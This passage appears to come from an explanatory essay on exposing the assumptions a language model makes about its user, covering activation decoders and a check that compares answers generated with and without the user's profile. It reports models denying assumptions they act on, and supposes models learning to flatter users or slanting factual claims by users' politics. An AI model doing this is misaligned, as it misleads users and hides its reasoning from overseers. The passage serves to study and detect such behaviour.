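Making a model's assumptions about its user visible is only useful if they are the ones the model acts on. Asking the model is unreliable, since models often deny making assumptions that show up in their other answers. Training a model to describe its user would bring back the human simulator problem, because if developers rewarded descriptions that users agreed with, the model could learn to show people what they already think of themselves. Decoders that read the user model from activations avoid some of this problem when researchers train them on the model's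 behavior instead of on what users say.

Even an accurate display may not reveal how the model uses an assumption. A user who has told the model "I'm a committed Democrat" won't be surprised to see that on a dashboard, but the dashboard won't show whether the model has slanted its account of a Supreme Court decision. The Spec forbids such slanting unless the user asks for a partisan view. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI doesn't want users to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization.

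A developer could check whether a model changes its factual claims to suit the user by generating a second answer without the user's profile and comparing the claims in the two. This would catch a model that defends the Court's decision to Republicans and attacks it to Democrats. It would work less well for assumptions the model makes about the user from the question's wording, because the developer can't remove the wording without changing the question.
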